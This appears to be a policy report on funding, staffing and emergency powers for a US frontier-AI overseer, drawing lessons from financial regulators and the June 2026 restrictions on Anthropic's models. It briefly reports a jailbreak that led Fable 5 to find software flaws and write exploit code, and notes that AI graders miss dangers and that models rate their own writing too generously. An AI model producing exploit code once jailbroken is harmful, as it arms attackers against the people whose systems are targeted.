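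A fixed transfer puts the burden of acting on those who want to end the funding, because money continues to flow until Congress passes a law to stop it. The Supreme Court upheld the CFPB's version in 2024, so Congress can probably authorise standing funding for an AI overseer too. But Congress can still cut such funding, as it did in 2025 when it lowered the CFPB's cap from 12 to 6.5 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The cut was part of a large tax and spending bill, which made it much easier to pass than a separate bill would have been.

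An industry levy is a compulsory charge on regulated firms. It can free the overseer from an annual vote on its budget, but it gives the companies some leverage, since their payments fall if they move, shrink or merge. They can also challenge the fee in court. How much these threats matter depends on how the levy is designed, and existing agencies have tried several designs.

### What fees have done to other regulators

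The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses. They pay about $5 million a year for each operating reactor and about $300 for each hour that staff spend on their applications. Congress still votes on the commission's budget every year, so politicians keep control of it. As reactors closed, the owners of the remaining ones had to pay more of the common costs, and in 2019 Congress capped the annual fee per reactor to limit the increase.

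In 1992, drug companies began paying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their drugs. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug with clinical data. The money paid for more reviewers, and the typical review time for standard drugs roughly halved within a decade. In return, the FDA agreed to deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA economists disputed their data. AI companies that paid for reviews would probably ask for deadlines too, and an overseer might approve a model because the deadline had arrived.

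Funding an overseer through company fees is risky if companies can switch to another overseer, as US banking shows. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charges national banks according to their assets, and charges more if a bank is in poor condition. Before the 2008 crisis, a lender could change its charter and pay a different supervisor. In March 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, left the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings institutions.

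The thrift office's largest payer was Washington Mutual, which provided 12 to 15 percent of its revenue. A Senate investigation found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there in five years, but the office did little to make the bank fix them. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, and Congress later abolished the thrift office. The fees may not fully explain the office's leniency, because its leaders also believed in light regulation. In 2003 its director posed with a chainsaw over a stack of banking rules. Still, an agency that competes for payers has a financial reason to be more lenient than its rivals. An AI levy should therefore apply to sales in the United States, wherever the developer is based, and only one agency should collect it.

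The European Union makes online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for their own supervision. The fee can't exceed 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide annual net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however much supervision it needs. Meta, which had to pay, complained that this shifted the cost to profitable companies.

Meta and TikTok sued over how the European Commission had counted users to set their supervisory fees. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out the counting method in individual decisions, when the law required a general regulation. The court did not strike down the fee itself, and it left the decisions in force for up to a year while the Commission corrected the error.

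A similar cap would not work for AI today. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had operating losses of $10.9 billion and $567 million, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. If such losses continued all year, the fee would raise nothing from either company.

### A $500 million levy on two companies

A levy on revenue would avoid that problem. Suppose Congress wanted $500 million a year for the overseer, 50 times what the government's testing centre now gets, and charged only OpenAI and Anthropic.

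Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. According to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, Anthropic's annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Together that is $135 billion, so the levy would be 0.37 percent. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's figure at only about $50 billion, which would make the total $115 billion and the levy 0.43 percent.

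None of these run rates is audited, so Congress should base the levy on the revenue companies record. In the third quarter OpenAI recorded $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Four such quarters would total $108 billion, so the levy would be 0.46 percent, with OpenAI paying $185 million and Anthropic $315 million. The law would also have to define revenue, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. Without a common definition, Anthropic would pay more for the same business.

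The overseer would depend on Anthropic for 63 percent of its budget, over four times the share that Washington Mutual provided to the thrift office. The table compares three ways to set the charge, assuming that when a company leaves, its customers do not move to its rival.

| Charge | Both pay | Anthropic leaves | OpenAI leaves | They merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46% of revenue | $500m | $185m | $315m | $500m |
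| $100m minimum each, plus 0.28% of revenue | $500m | $211m | $289m | $400m |
| Fixed budget, adjustable rate | $500m | $500m, at 1.25% | $500m, at 0.74% | $500m |

If a company failed, many of its customers would probably switch to a competitor. If OpenAI closed and half its revenue moved to Anthropic, the 0.46 percent levy would raise about $407 million. The overseer might also need more money that year, for instance to protect the failed company's models from theft.

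A minimum charge would be of limited help. It would keep money coming from a developer whose sales had collapsed but which was still training dangerous models. But the overseer would still lose a minimum payment whenever a developer left or two developers merged. A minimum of $100 million would also take a tenth of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $1 billion.

If each company paid a slightly higher levy of 0.56 percent for five years, the overseer could save a full year's budget as a reserve. With the levy then fixed at 0.46 percent, the reserve would cover the lost revenue for 19 months if Anthropic left and for 32 months if OpenAI did. Congress would have that long to find new money before the overseer had to cut its examiners.

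An adjustable rate protects the budget best, and it can be changed as the companies grow. You and Bye estimate that the two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. A rate of 1.67 percent, set in January to raise $500 million a year, would have been raising $1.75 billion a year by August. Thomas proposes a levy on computing providers, with upper and lower bounds set as percentages of spending on computing power. Those bounds would rise with spending, so Congress would still need to set a limit in dollars.

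Neither company is likely to leave just to avoid the levy. OpenAI's share would be about $46 million a quarter, less than half a percent of its operating loss. But a company might threaten to leave because it disliked the supervision, and the overseer would then have to consider its own budget when deciding whether to hold back a model. Including Google, Meta and other developers in the levy would make the overseer less dependent on these two companies, but the law would need a rule for separating the added companies' AI revenue from their other revenue.

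### What Congress would give up

Congress can keep the overseer's budget from depending on any one company's payment by sending the levy to the Treasury. The Treasury would pay the overseer a fixed $500 million a year, adjusted for inflation, whatever the companies paid. If Anthropic left, taxpayers would cover the $315 million gap until Congress changed the levy. This would copy the most useful feature of the Fed's finances, that supervisors need not worry about losing a payer.

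Guaranteed funding would weaken Congress's control over the overseer. If Congress thought the overseer had failed, it would need a new law to cut the budget, and the president could veto that law. Since the president could probably still dismiss the overseer's leaders, guaranteed funding could make the agency less independent overall.

Congress could limit this loss by guaranteeing money only for the separate body that tests models and publishes the results. That body has the best chance of keeping its members' legal protection, and a government that disliked its findings would find it harder to cut its funding quietly. The agency that stops models and fines companies could rely on yearly appropriations, even if the levy paid for those too. Renewing the testing body's funding every five years, as Congress does with drug-review fees, would be a reasonable compromise. The money would outlast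 a single presidential term, and Congress could end the arrangement by not renewing it, without having to override a veto.

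## Hiring people who understand the models

A guaranteed budget is of little use to an AI overseer that can't hire anyone able to test a frontier model. Financial regulators have had a milder version of this problem, and Congress responded by exempting them from ordinary civil-service pay.

### Pay at the Fed and the banking agencies

Section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Board set its own employees' pay. Congress sets only the governors' salaries, and some senior staff earn more than the governors they advise. The twelve regional Reserve Banks pay even more, and the president of the New York Fed earns over $450,000.

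In 1989, after hundreds of savings institutions had failed, Congress gave the FDIC, the OCC and several other agencies similar freedom to set their own pay. The law requires them to try to keep their pay comparable, which discourages them from bidding for each other's examiners. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission its own exemption in 2002. The best-paid specialists at these agencies now earn roughly $250,000 or more, while most career officials elsewhere in the government can't earn more than $197,200.

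### Pay at the AI institutes and the companies

CAISSI, the American testing centre, has no such exemption. In December 2025, when it was still called CAISI, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a research scientist job at $120,579 to $195,200. Two months later, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) listed a range of $121,785 to $197,200. The top of each range is that year's general cap on federal pay.

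Britain uses an allowance to pay technical staff at its AI Security Institute more than its own pay scales permit. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advertisement for the institute, lists a top package of £145,000, made up of £68,770 in base salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". The EU's AI Office has hired technical specialists on fixed-term contracts that start at roughly €50,000 a year before allowances, though EU staff pay less tax than most Europeans.

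Companies pay far more than the federal government. Thomas estimated a good AI engineer's pay at about $1 million a year, and OpenAI's stock awards alone reportedly averaged around $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* describes even the highest federal salaries, around $250,000, as a fraction of what companies offer "median AI talent".

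| Employer | Top pay for specialists | How many times higher $1 million is |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $197,200 | 5.1 |
| UK AI Security Institute | about $193,000 (at $1.33 to the pound) | 5.2 |
| US financial regulators | about $250,000 | 4.0 |

The gap in banking is much smaller. In US wage statistics for 2024, the median financial examiner earned about $90,000 and the median financial manager about $160,000, or 1.8 times as much. The comparison is rough because some examiners work for companies and star traders earn many times more than managers. But a bank examiner who joins a bank can usually expect a good raise, while an AI tester who joins a developer may earn five times as much.

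### Britain hires more people for similar pay

Pay does not seem to be the main obstacle to recruiting, since Britain's AI Security Institute has done much better than its American counterpart with almost the same top salaries. It has about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). One of its early recruits, Geoffrey Irving, had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute tested more than 30 advanced models in the two years to December 2025, and its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested.

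Part of the explanation is that American companies pay more than British ones, so a salary of $197,200 is less competitive in San Francisco, where CAISSI has an office, than £145,000 is in London. But the British institute also has £66 million a year and a government promise of continued funding. CAISSI's $10 million would cover the salaries of only 50 people at the top of its scale, with nothing left for pensions, computers or rent. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

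Potential recruits also have reason to doubt that a job there will last, because the centre lost two directors in 2026. The first, Collin Burns, was a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, notes that Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon when the Commerce Department replaced him, but the department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

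Ordinary staff have little security either. According to a NIST vacancy notice, new employees may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they lose their jobs unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them serves the public interest. In deciding, the agency may consider the goals of the government as a whole. A tester who reported that a favoured company's model was dangerous would have to worry that the agency would refuse to certify them. Congress could protect an overseer's leaders from dismissal without protecting its testers.

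Two other American agencies have had staffing problems that had little to do with salaries. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026). Officials told government auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was being restructured. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, lost about a third of its staff after President Trump returned to office and is now trying to rebuild. International Business Times UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that about 250 of its recruits were waiting for security clearance in September. But a separate federal programme has hired nearly 500 engineers from private companies, so the government can still attract technical people when it tries.

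Security rules also shrink the pool of candidates. CAISI's research job was open only to US citizens, which excludes many of the researchers at American AI companies. The British institute has asked applicants for at least two years' residence in the UK and willingness to undergo deeper vetting, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. An overseer could reserve these checks for people who handle classified material, but it would need them most often for tests involving biological weapons and hacking.

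### Knowledge that stays inside the companies

The Fed can recruit from a large academic profession. Its Board employs more than 400 economists with doctorates, and most of what they need to know about inflation is in published papers. A student can learn it at any good university, and much of it will still be useful in ten years. Fed economists also publish research, so they keep their standing in the field and can return to a university.

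Bank examiners need more practical knowledge, but agencies can teach it. The OCC hires graduates and spends about five years turning them into commissioned examiners. If an AI overseer took that long to train its testers, developers would long since have replaced the models the testers had studied.

The people who know most about new models work for a few companies that keep their methods secret. Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that expertise in evaluating frontier models barely exists outside these companies. Her paper, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a plan for federal AI rules that OpenAI released in June. OpenAI wants the government's testing centre to develop its methods with the industry. Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable, but wants the centre to publish the methods, have outsiders check them, and keep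 the final say. Otherwise developers could decide what counts as dangerous without changing the law.

But the companies don't hold all the relevant knowledge. Virologists in universities and government laboratories know more than most AI engineers about what it takes to grow a pathogen, and intelligence agencies know which groups are trying. Khan counts this expertise as a government advantage, though she notes that agencies lack a workable way to share secret data with the testing centre. An overseer could therefore build its own expertise in judging harms and concentrate its most expensive hiring on people who understand how the models work.

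Access to models helps an overseer recruit staff as well as test systems. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a university loses access to the newest systems. The AI Security Institute can offer recruits access to models from several developers before release, along with priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. An overseer with a legal right to examine every frontier model could offer researchers the chance to study all the rivals' systems side by side, which no company can.

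Khan thinks getting enough computing power for the work is a smaller problem than finding staff, because running a finished model costs far less than training one. But MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the British institute warned in July 2026 that low-cost tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Khan and the institute can both be right, because a $1 million test costs very little compared with training a frontier model, but ten of them would use up CAISSI's whole budget.

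### A check that weakens when testers are busy

Under OpenAI's plan, developers would have to let the centre evaluate their most capable models before release. The centre could recommend changes but couldn't stop a release. If it missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Gottheimer and Lawler's bill has the same weakness.

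Suppose five developers each submit a new model every two months, for a total of 30 a year. If a thorough test takes ten people one month, an overseer with 20 testers can test 24 models a year, and the other six reach the public untested. Five more testers would be enough if submissions were spread evenly over the year. But if all five developers submitted models in the same month, the overseer would need 50 testers. A developer that feared a bad result could choose to submit its model in a busy month.

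Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. An understaffed overseer could then delay developers' models, which would give developers a reason to lobby for a bigger staff. The limit would need to be firm, or a president could hold up a company's model indefinitely by refusing to hire testers.

### Exempting the overseer from the pay cap

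Copying the banking agencies would raise CAISI's top pay from $197,200 to perhaps $250,000. That might persuade some people who are already drawn to public service, but a developer could still offer four times as much.

Matching the companies' pay would be affordable. Fifty specialists at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, which is a tenth of the $500 million levy in the earlier example and half of the roughly $100 million a year that Khan finds implied in a draft House bill. The difficulty is political, since these employees would earn more than twice the president's salary of $400,000. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company, offers a precedent. It bases pay on surveys of what private companies offer, and its chief executive has earned several million dollars a year. But Congress has never allowed a regulator to pay that much.

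As a middle course, the overseer could pay a small group of specialists around $500,000. That is still half the market rate, so the overseer would depend on people who wanted the work for other reasons. The British institute has found such people at much lower salaries, which suggests that a modest exemption could help a lot if the jobs were also secure and interesting.

OpenAI proposes hiring rules like those Congress gave the CHIPS programme, which subsidises computer-chip factories. Khan replies that these rules would speed up hiring without closing the pay gap. CAISSI can already hire faster in some fields, because NIST can hire directly, without ranking applicants, where there is a severe shortage of candidates.

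### Engineers who come for two years

OpenAI also suggests that researchers from industry work in government for short periods. This would keep the overseer's knowledge up to date, and researchers might accept a large pay cut for two years but not for twenty. CAISSI's appointments can already last up to four years.

However, short tours waste a lot of time. If clearance and training take six months, an engineer on a two-year tour is fully useful for only 18 months. In a team of 40, about ten people would be in clearance or training at any time. Four-year tours would cut that to five, but by the end the engineers' knowledge of their old companies would be badly out of date.

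Visiting engineers may also still have a financial stake in the industry, which is a larger problem. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and NIST requires new staff to report their holdings within 30 days. A former Anthropic employee who still owns Anthropic shares could gain from a decision to delay OpenAI's model, so keeping that employee away from Anthropic's models isn't enough. An overseer would have to require its testers to sell all their shares in developers, but shares that don't trade on an exchange can be hard to sell.

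Employees who leave before their shares vest can lose them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns, two months before he would have received his first shares. He told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's valuation. Few people will give up that much for a government job, so the overseer might do better to recruit people just after their shares vest.

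An engineer who expects to return to a developer also has a reason not to offend it. Senior bank examiners can't work for a bank they have recently examined until a year after they leave government. Khan wants cooling-off periods for AI too, and rules on when staff must step aside, and notes that OpenAI's plan contains neither. A year out of the field would hurt an AI engineer's career more than a bank examiner's. The overseer could make the rule easier to accept by paying departing testers during that year. If 20 people left each year on salaries of $250,000, this would cost $5 million a year.

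### Hiring outside evaluators

The government could also pay outside organisations to test models, since contractors don't have to follow federal pay scales. CAISI has taken early steps toward this. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites guest researchers as well as employees, and NIST says the centre has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit.

Contractors avoid the pay cap, but they recruit from the same small group of experts. Khan doubts that enough qualified assessors exist today. She adds that governments usually rely on private assessors when they have too many products to check themselves, whereas there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might be quicker to organise and easier to keep independent. Contractors may also work for the companies whose models they examine. Officials who can't run a test themselves will struggle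 to notice when a contractor has run it badly.

Outside help makes most sense for narrow subjects. An overseer might need a specialist in a particular family of viruses for three weeks a year, and employing that person full-time would be wasteful.

### Using AI to test AI

AI systems can already do some of the reading involved in testing models. Suppose a tester records 10,000 conversations with a new model, and 100 of them contain dangerous help. An AI grader catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones, or 495. People then read 575 conversations instead of 10,000, so a small staff could test many more models.

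The grader has missed 20 dangerous conversations, though, and a spot check is unlikely to show how serious this is. If people read 500 of the conversations the grader passed, they should expect to find about one of the 20. A better check is to plant 200 conversations that experts already know to be dangerous. A grader that misses a fifth of dangerous conversations will miss about 40 of these, too many for the testers to overlook. But this check works only for dangers the experts have thought of.

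The AI models most capable of grading other models are likely to come from the companies under review. An Anthropic model grading another Anthropic model might share its blind spots, and researchers have found that some language models rate their own writing too generously. Using an OpenAI model would avoid some of these problems, but it could mean sending Anthropic's secrets to a rival's computers. Either company could also change its model without warning, so that this year's results were no longer comparable with last year's.

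The overseer could run open-weight models on its own machines, which would solve the problems of secrecy and sudden changes. But some of the strongest, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, are Chinese, and CAISI has examined both as foreign systems. It would be safer to require developers to supply fixed copies of their models for the government's computers, and to have graders from at least two companies read every conversation. Staff could then focus on the conversations where the graders disagreed and check some where they agreed.

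## Acting fast in a crisis and answering for it afterwards

Testing a new model thoroughly can take weeks, but a report that criminals can misuse a model may require a decision the same day. Central banks face similar deadlines in financial panics, when they have to commit money first and answer for it later. Since 2008, the US Federal Reserve has used its emergency power, Congress and the courts have examined what it did, and Congress has rewritten the law.

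### The Fed's loan to AIG

Section 13(3) dates from 1932. Until 2010 it let the Fed lend to almost any person or company without outside approval, if the circumstances were "unusual and exigent" and at least five governors agreed. The regional Reserve Bank making the loan had to be satisfied with the borrower's security and have evidence that the borrower couldn't get adequate credit from other banks.

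In September 2008 the insurer AIG was running out of cash. It had sold contracts promising to cover other companies' losses on mortgage securities, and when rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September, the buyers could demand billions more in collateral. A group of banks considered a private loan and decided against it. On 16 September the Fed authorised a two-year loan of up to $85 billion. AIG's directors accepted the terms that evening, and the Fed announced the loan at 9 p.m.

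The terms were harsh. AIG paid 8.5 percentage points more than a standard interbank rate, pledged its assets as security and gave the government a 79.9 percent stake. Later help from the Fed and the Treasury raised the total commitment to about $182 billion. AIG repaid the Fed's loan in January 2011, and the Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012. The Fed and the Treasury together got back about $22.7 billion more than they had put in.

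The profit does not show whether the Fed acted well. In June 2010 a panel that Congress had set up to oversee the bailouts concluded that the Fed had not exhausted its other options before committing the money. The panel also criticised the treatment of AIG's trading partners, mostly large banks. They received the full $62 billion face value of securities that AIG had insured, when the Fed might have pressed them to accept less. AIG did not publish their names until March 2009.

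The courts took longer. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive, sued the government in 2011 and eventually asked for about $40 billion. In 2015 a judge ruled that section 13(3) let the Fed charge interest but not take ownership of a borrower. He awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would probably have lost everything. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the ruling on the shares because the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018, so nearly ten years after the loan there was still no final answer on whether the Fed had been allowed to take the shares.

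### The limits Congress added in 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act stopped the Fed from using section 13(3) to rescue a single company. The Fed can still lend through programmes open to a broad class of borrowers, which its own rules define as at least five, but it needs the Treasury secretary's approval and can't lend to insolvent borrowers. Within seven days it must send Congress its reasons, the main terms and the names of any borrowers, with updates every 30 days. It can ask the congressional committees to keep the names confidential for a time, but must publish the details of each loan a year after the programme closes. Under a 2015 Fed rule, new lending ends after a year unless the Board and the Treasury secretary renew the programme.

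These steps needn't take long. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, 10 March 2023, and the Fed announced a new lending programme that Sunday, with the Treasury secretary's approval. The programme stopped making new loans a year later. The secretary can also withhold approval, as Steven Mnuchin did in November 2020 when he refused to extend several pandemic programmes that the Fed wanted to keep.

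Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who led the rescues of 2008, have argued that later limits on the Fed's emergency lending went too far and left their successors with fewer tools. The Fed could not make its 2008 loan to AIG under current law. An AI overseer that copied the Fed faithfully would have similar limits, and would need an elected government's consent for its most drastic decisions.

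### A bond purchase with an end date

The Bank of England showed in 2022 how an end date can help. On 23 September the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts, and the price of long-term government bonds fell sharply. Many pension schemes had invested through funds that borrowed against these bonds. As prices fell, lenders demanded more collateral, and the funds sold bonds to raise it, which pushed prices down further.

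On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term bonds a day until 14 October. It later raised the daily limit but kept the end date, and on 11 October Andrew Bailey told the funds they had three days left. The deadline put pressure on the funds to raise cash and reassured investors that the Bank had not begun financing the government's deficit. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of bonds in all and had sold them all by 12 January 2023, at a profit. The Treasury had agreed to cover any loss. A deputy governor sent a parliamentary committee a detailed explanation a week after the purchases began.

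OMFIF's *Building the bridge between authorities* argues that central banks and finance ministries should agree in normal times on the terms of joint operations. If they wait for a crisis, one side may hold all the leverage. The article also argues that investors should be able to see that both sides are following the rules, and that every joint operation should have a defined trigger and end.

The American and British cases together suggest that a well-designed emergency power needs a trigger written into law, a quick decision, approval by a second authority, an end date, disclosure and a later review. When the US government restricted two AI developers in June 2026, it acted quickly but met few of the other requirements.

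### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying system, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

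The letter applied "until further notice", threatened civil and criminal penalties, and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The public could read it only because Bloomberg published a copy four days later.

Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. The jailbroken Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic says that in its own tests,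 every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same code.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of future models (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). He also announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). No statute gives the department a general power to approve AI models.

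OpenAI's case left even less of a written record. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want this to become the "long-term default". Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cites The Information. Lutnick also phoned Altman to warn against going ahead without the agreement of more agencies. The executive order of 2 June had described such reviews as voluntary. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

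### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. The department can send one immediately, without the public comment period a new regulation normally requires. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

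An AI model fits these rules less well than a chip does. The letter covered foreigners from every country, but the regulation it cited concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user sees answers but never the model's weights or source code, and under the department's own rules, potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it. The department could reply that foreign companies can extract some of the technology by training their own models on Fable 5's answers.

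Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible, because some of a model's answers might be controlled information, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But he notes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it.

No court settled the question. Legion, a legal-technology company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, saying that losing Fable 5 threatened its survival (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case two weeks later because the controls had ended (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Legion would have had a difficult case anyway. The export-control statute exempts these decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so challengers mostly have to argue that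 the department broke the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers.

Courts have had time to review a longer dispute, over the Pentagon's decision earlier in 2026 to label Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California called this "unlawful retaliation" in August. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon. The government had to defend its reasons in both courts.

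The main public review of the June letter was a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He said the letter rested on an evaluation of the model's risks, and that the government's testing centre does such work. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers have since tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, Congress should ask what the centre had concluded before 12 June.

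### Presidential regulation

Ramzanali and Lenhart see the June restrictions as examples of "presidential regulation", a practice Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) had already criticised in *Presidential Regulation*. The term covers economic rules that the president's administration makes under its existing powers, without a new statute or the usual rulemaking procedure. As Ramzanali and Lenhart summarise it, Meyer and Sitaraman consider such rules less transparent, less accountable and less stable.

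The June events fit this description. Anthropic could legally offer Fable 5 to foreigners on 9 June, could not on 12 June and could again on 30 June. The government never published a standard that explained these changes, so other developers can't tell which jailbreak would lead to the same order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process, which puts pressure on them to follow it. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

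The need for speed doesn't explain why the Commerce Department gave no reasons and set no end date. Speed is the obvious defence, since Congress would need months to pass a law and the executive order on testing was only ten days old when Lutnick sent his letter. But the Fed can open a lending programme over a weekend and still has to meet a legal test, get the Treasury's approval and report to Congress within a week. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts.

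### Emergency powers in Europe and in American proposals

The European Commission has had legal powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If the tests raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk on a European scale, it can order the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and can go to the EU's courts. Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear them afterwards.

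These powers concern models on the European market, so they offer less protection against a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission also relies on developers to report serious incidents, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty depends on a single contested definition.

In the United States, Sunstein would let his proposed commission issue emergency rules and orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats". The "or" would allow it to act against a modest danger that is close or a catastrophe that is years away, while the FRONTIER Act requires a risk to be both catastrophic and imminent. Agencies can already skip public comment on a rule if they have good cause, but Sunstein would prefer an explicit emergency power, probably with court review. He doesn't mention an end date. By contrast, Ramzanali and Lenhart report that a draft bill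 Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers set such a strict threshold for blocking a model that critics doubt anyone would ever use the power, and that Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

| | Fed lending since 2010 | June letter to Anthropic | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unusual and exigent circumstances | Military-intelligence use abroad | Serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
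| Second approval | Treasury secretary | None | None | None |
| End date | One year, renewable | None | None required | 45 days, then 90, renewable |
| Reasons | To Congress within seven days | None given | In the decision | In the final order |
| Courts | Possible but slow | Very limited review | EU courts | Federal court in Washington |

### Stopping a model is not like lending money

The Fed's loan to AIG could be repaid, and because the Fed was risking its own money, it had a reason to be careful and took security. A department that orders a model stopped loses almost nothing itself. Anthropic lost sales, Legion's engineers lost their main tool, and the organisations using Mythos 5 lost a defence against hackers for two weeks or more. Congress could make the government pay compensation when a review finds an order unjustified, but an official who feared a large bill might then hesitate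 to stop a dangerous model.

Orders can also be imprecise. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can track. Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint of a kind, but the company could block access quickly only by blocking everyone, including Americans. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees from a model may exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it.

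A stop order may also come too late. An emergency loan can end a panic that has already begun, because depositors who see that a bank has cash are less likely to withdraw theirs. But by 12 June, Fable 5 had been public for three days, and anyone who had used it to find a flaw in a bank's software still knew about the flaw after Anthropic switched the model off. The government had also missed an earlier chance to object. Anthropic says US officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and The Decoder cites a report that the authorities raised no objections to the planned release. An emergency power works best as a backup to regular examination before release.

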